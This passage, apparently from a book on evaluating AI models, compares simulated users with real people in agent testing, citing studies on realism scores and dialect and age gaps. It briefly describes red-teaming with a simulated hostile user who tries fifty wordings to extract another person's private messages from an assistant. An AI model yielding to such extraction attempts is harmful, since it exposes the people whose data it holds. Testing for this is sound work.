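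The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people. The models gave their details all at once, while a person might give only a first name and wait for the next question. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. When something went wrong, people wrote things like "this is ridiculous", while the simulated users tended to try another approach.

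Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores, four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match, and one for how closely the customers' ratings match. For each kind of behaviour, they compare the simulated figure M with the human figure H:

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, scored 76.0 on the index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

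Better models weren't reliably better at playing customers. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models specially trained to imitate users or people all scored below 68. In a small trial, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a description of a more realistic customer. It behaved more like a human in some ways, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The real gap may be wider, because the human participants were also playing a role. They had read about someone else's cancelled flight and were not at risk of losing a holiday themselves.

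### What matching averages conceal

Zhou and colleagues' formula compares group averages. A simulator whose customers were each polite in 15.3 percent of their messages would score 100 for politeness, even if the human average came from a few very polite people and many curt ones.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show how misleading an average can be. They ran shopping tasks from τ-bench five times each with a simulated customer and chose 18: three that the agent never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to three that it always completed. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50 percent. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the same tasks with the same agent.

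The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, which looks like a nearly perfect match. It succeeded only 39.4 percent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Among those speakers aged 55 or over, it succeeded 33.4 percent of the time, though this group had only 22 people.

Even the match for the first group hides errors, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and human success at each level of difficulty and averaged the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction. The average was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of the other dialect. Among all the American participants, the agent completed 30.8 percent of the tasks on which it had always failed with the simulated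 customer, but only 39 percent of those on which it had succeeded three times out of five. Chance explains part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes.

The causes of failure also differed between conversations with people and those with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people, compared with 40 percent of those with simulated customers. Simulation therefore draws attention away from people's misunderstandings, where overreliance often begins, and toward the agent's mistakes.

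Suppose that ten of 100 people using Ruth's assistant approve every fraudulent bill and the other 90 approve none. A simulation in which every user approves one fraudulent bill in ten would have the same average. The team might accept a 10 percent error rate without learning that ten households would pay every fraudulent bill they receive. A simulated Ruth also doesn't get tired or have to cook dinner, so the team can learn little from her fortieth approval about how a tired person would respond to a fortieth request.

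Simulated users may not include hostile ones. If one real customer in a thousand is hostile, a study with three thousand of them would probably include at least one. Three thousand runs of the same polite simulated customer may include none, because every run is a variation on one model's idea of a customer. The team has to add hostile customers like Colin to the simulation deliberately.

Once it has done so, the team can have the simulated Colin ask for Ruth's messages in fifty different wordings. If one of them works, the team has found a real gap in that version of the assistant. Simulated users also allow tests that would be wrong with people. A team can check whether the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a simulated patient, because nobody will take it. These tests still won't show how many husbands would try what Colin tried, or what a desperate person would do after reading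 the reply.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulated users, then a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. This is a sensible way to check which of two agents is better. A team looking for harm should also choose the people deliberately and include older users and dialect speakers, for whom the simulation is likely to be least accurate.

### Choosing between a person, a model and a prototype

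| | Human wizard | Language-model wizard | Early working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic errors | Few, unless the team plants them | Many in what the assistant writes, if the product will use a similar model | Most, including wrong clicks and purchases |
| Speed | Slow replies, one session at a time | Fast replies, many sessions at once | The agent's own speed, which may be slow |
| Control | High, even in the middle of a session | Partial, because the model may not follow its instructions | Lowest, because the website can also cause surprises |
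| Safety | The wizard can hold back a harmful reply | Needs filters or a person watching | Can also spend money and expose private data |
| Abilities that no model has | Yes, if a person has them | No | No |

The prototype is clearly best for finding errors, provided that it resembles the product. If a company tests one model and sells another, it has studied the errors of the wrong model. A model can also change while keeping its name, and Williams and colleagues warn that versions differ in ways outsiders can't see. A team should therefore choose one version before a study starts and repeat part of the study when the version changes.

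Control matters most in experiments with planted errors, where every participant has to see the same false bill. A script provides that consistency more reliably than a person or a model. The human wizard becomes useful when Ruth asks an unexpected question about the bill, because a person can answer it without giving the experiment away. Playing the wizard is hard work. Miniota and colleagues mention an earlier robot study in which wizards had difficulty paying attention, making decisions, carrying them out and reflecting on them. They also mention Wizundry, a system that divides the work among several people.

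The prototype needs the most safeguards. The coffee study used a real account, but a team could avoid much of that risk by using a copy of the website and play money. A language-model wizard that can only talk can still upset someone, so a study about marriages or debts needs a person who can step in.

A person is still the best choice for simulating abilities that no model has yet, unless those abilities require superhuman speed. A perceptive person can play an assistant that has better judgement than any current model and always knows which of Ruth's secrets to keep. If her son still hates having the assistant read his messages, a better model won't solve the problem, and the company can find that out before it builds anything.
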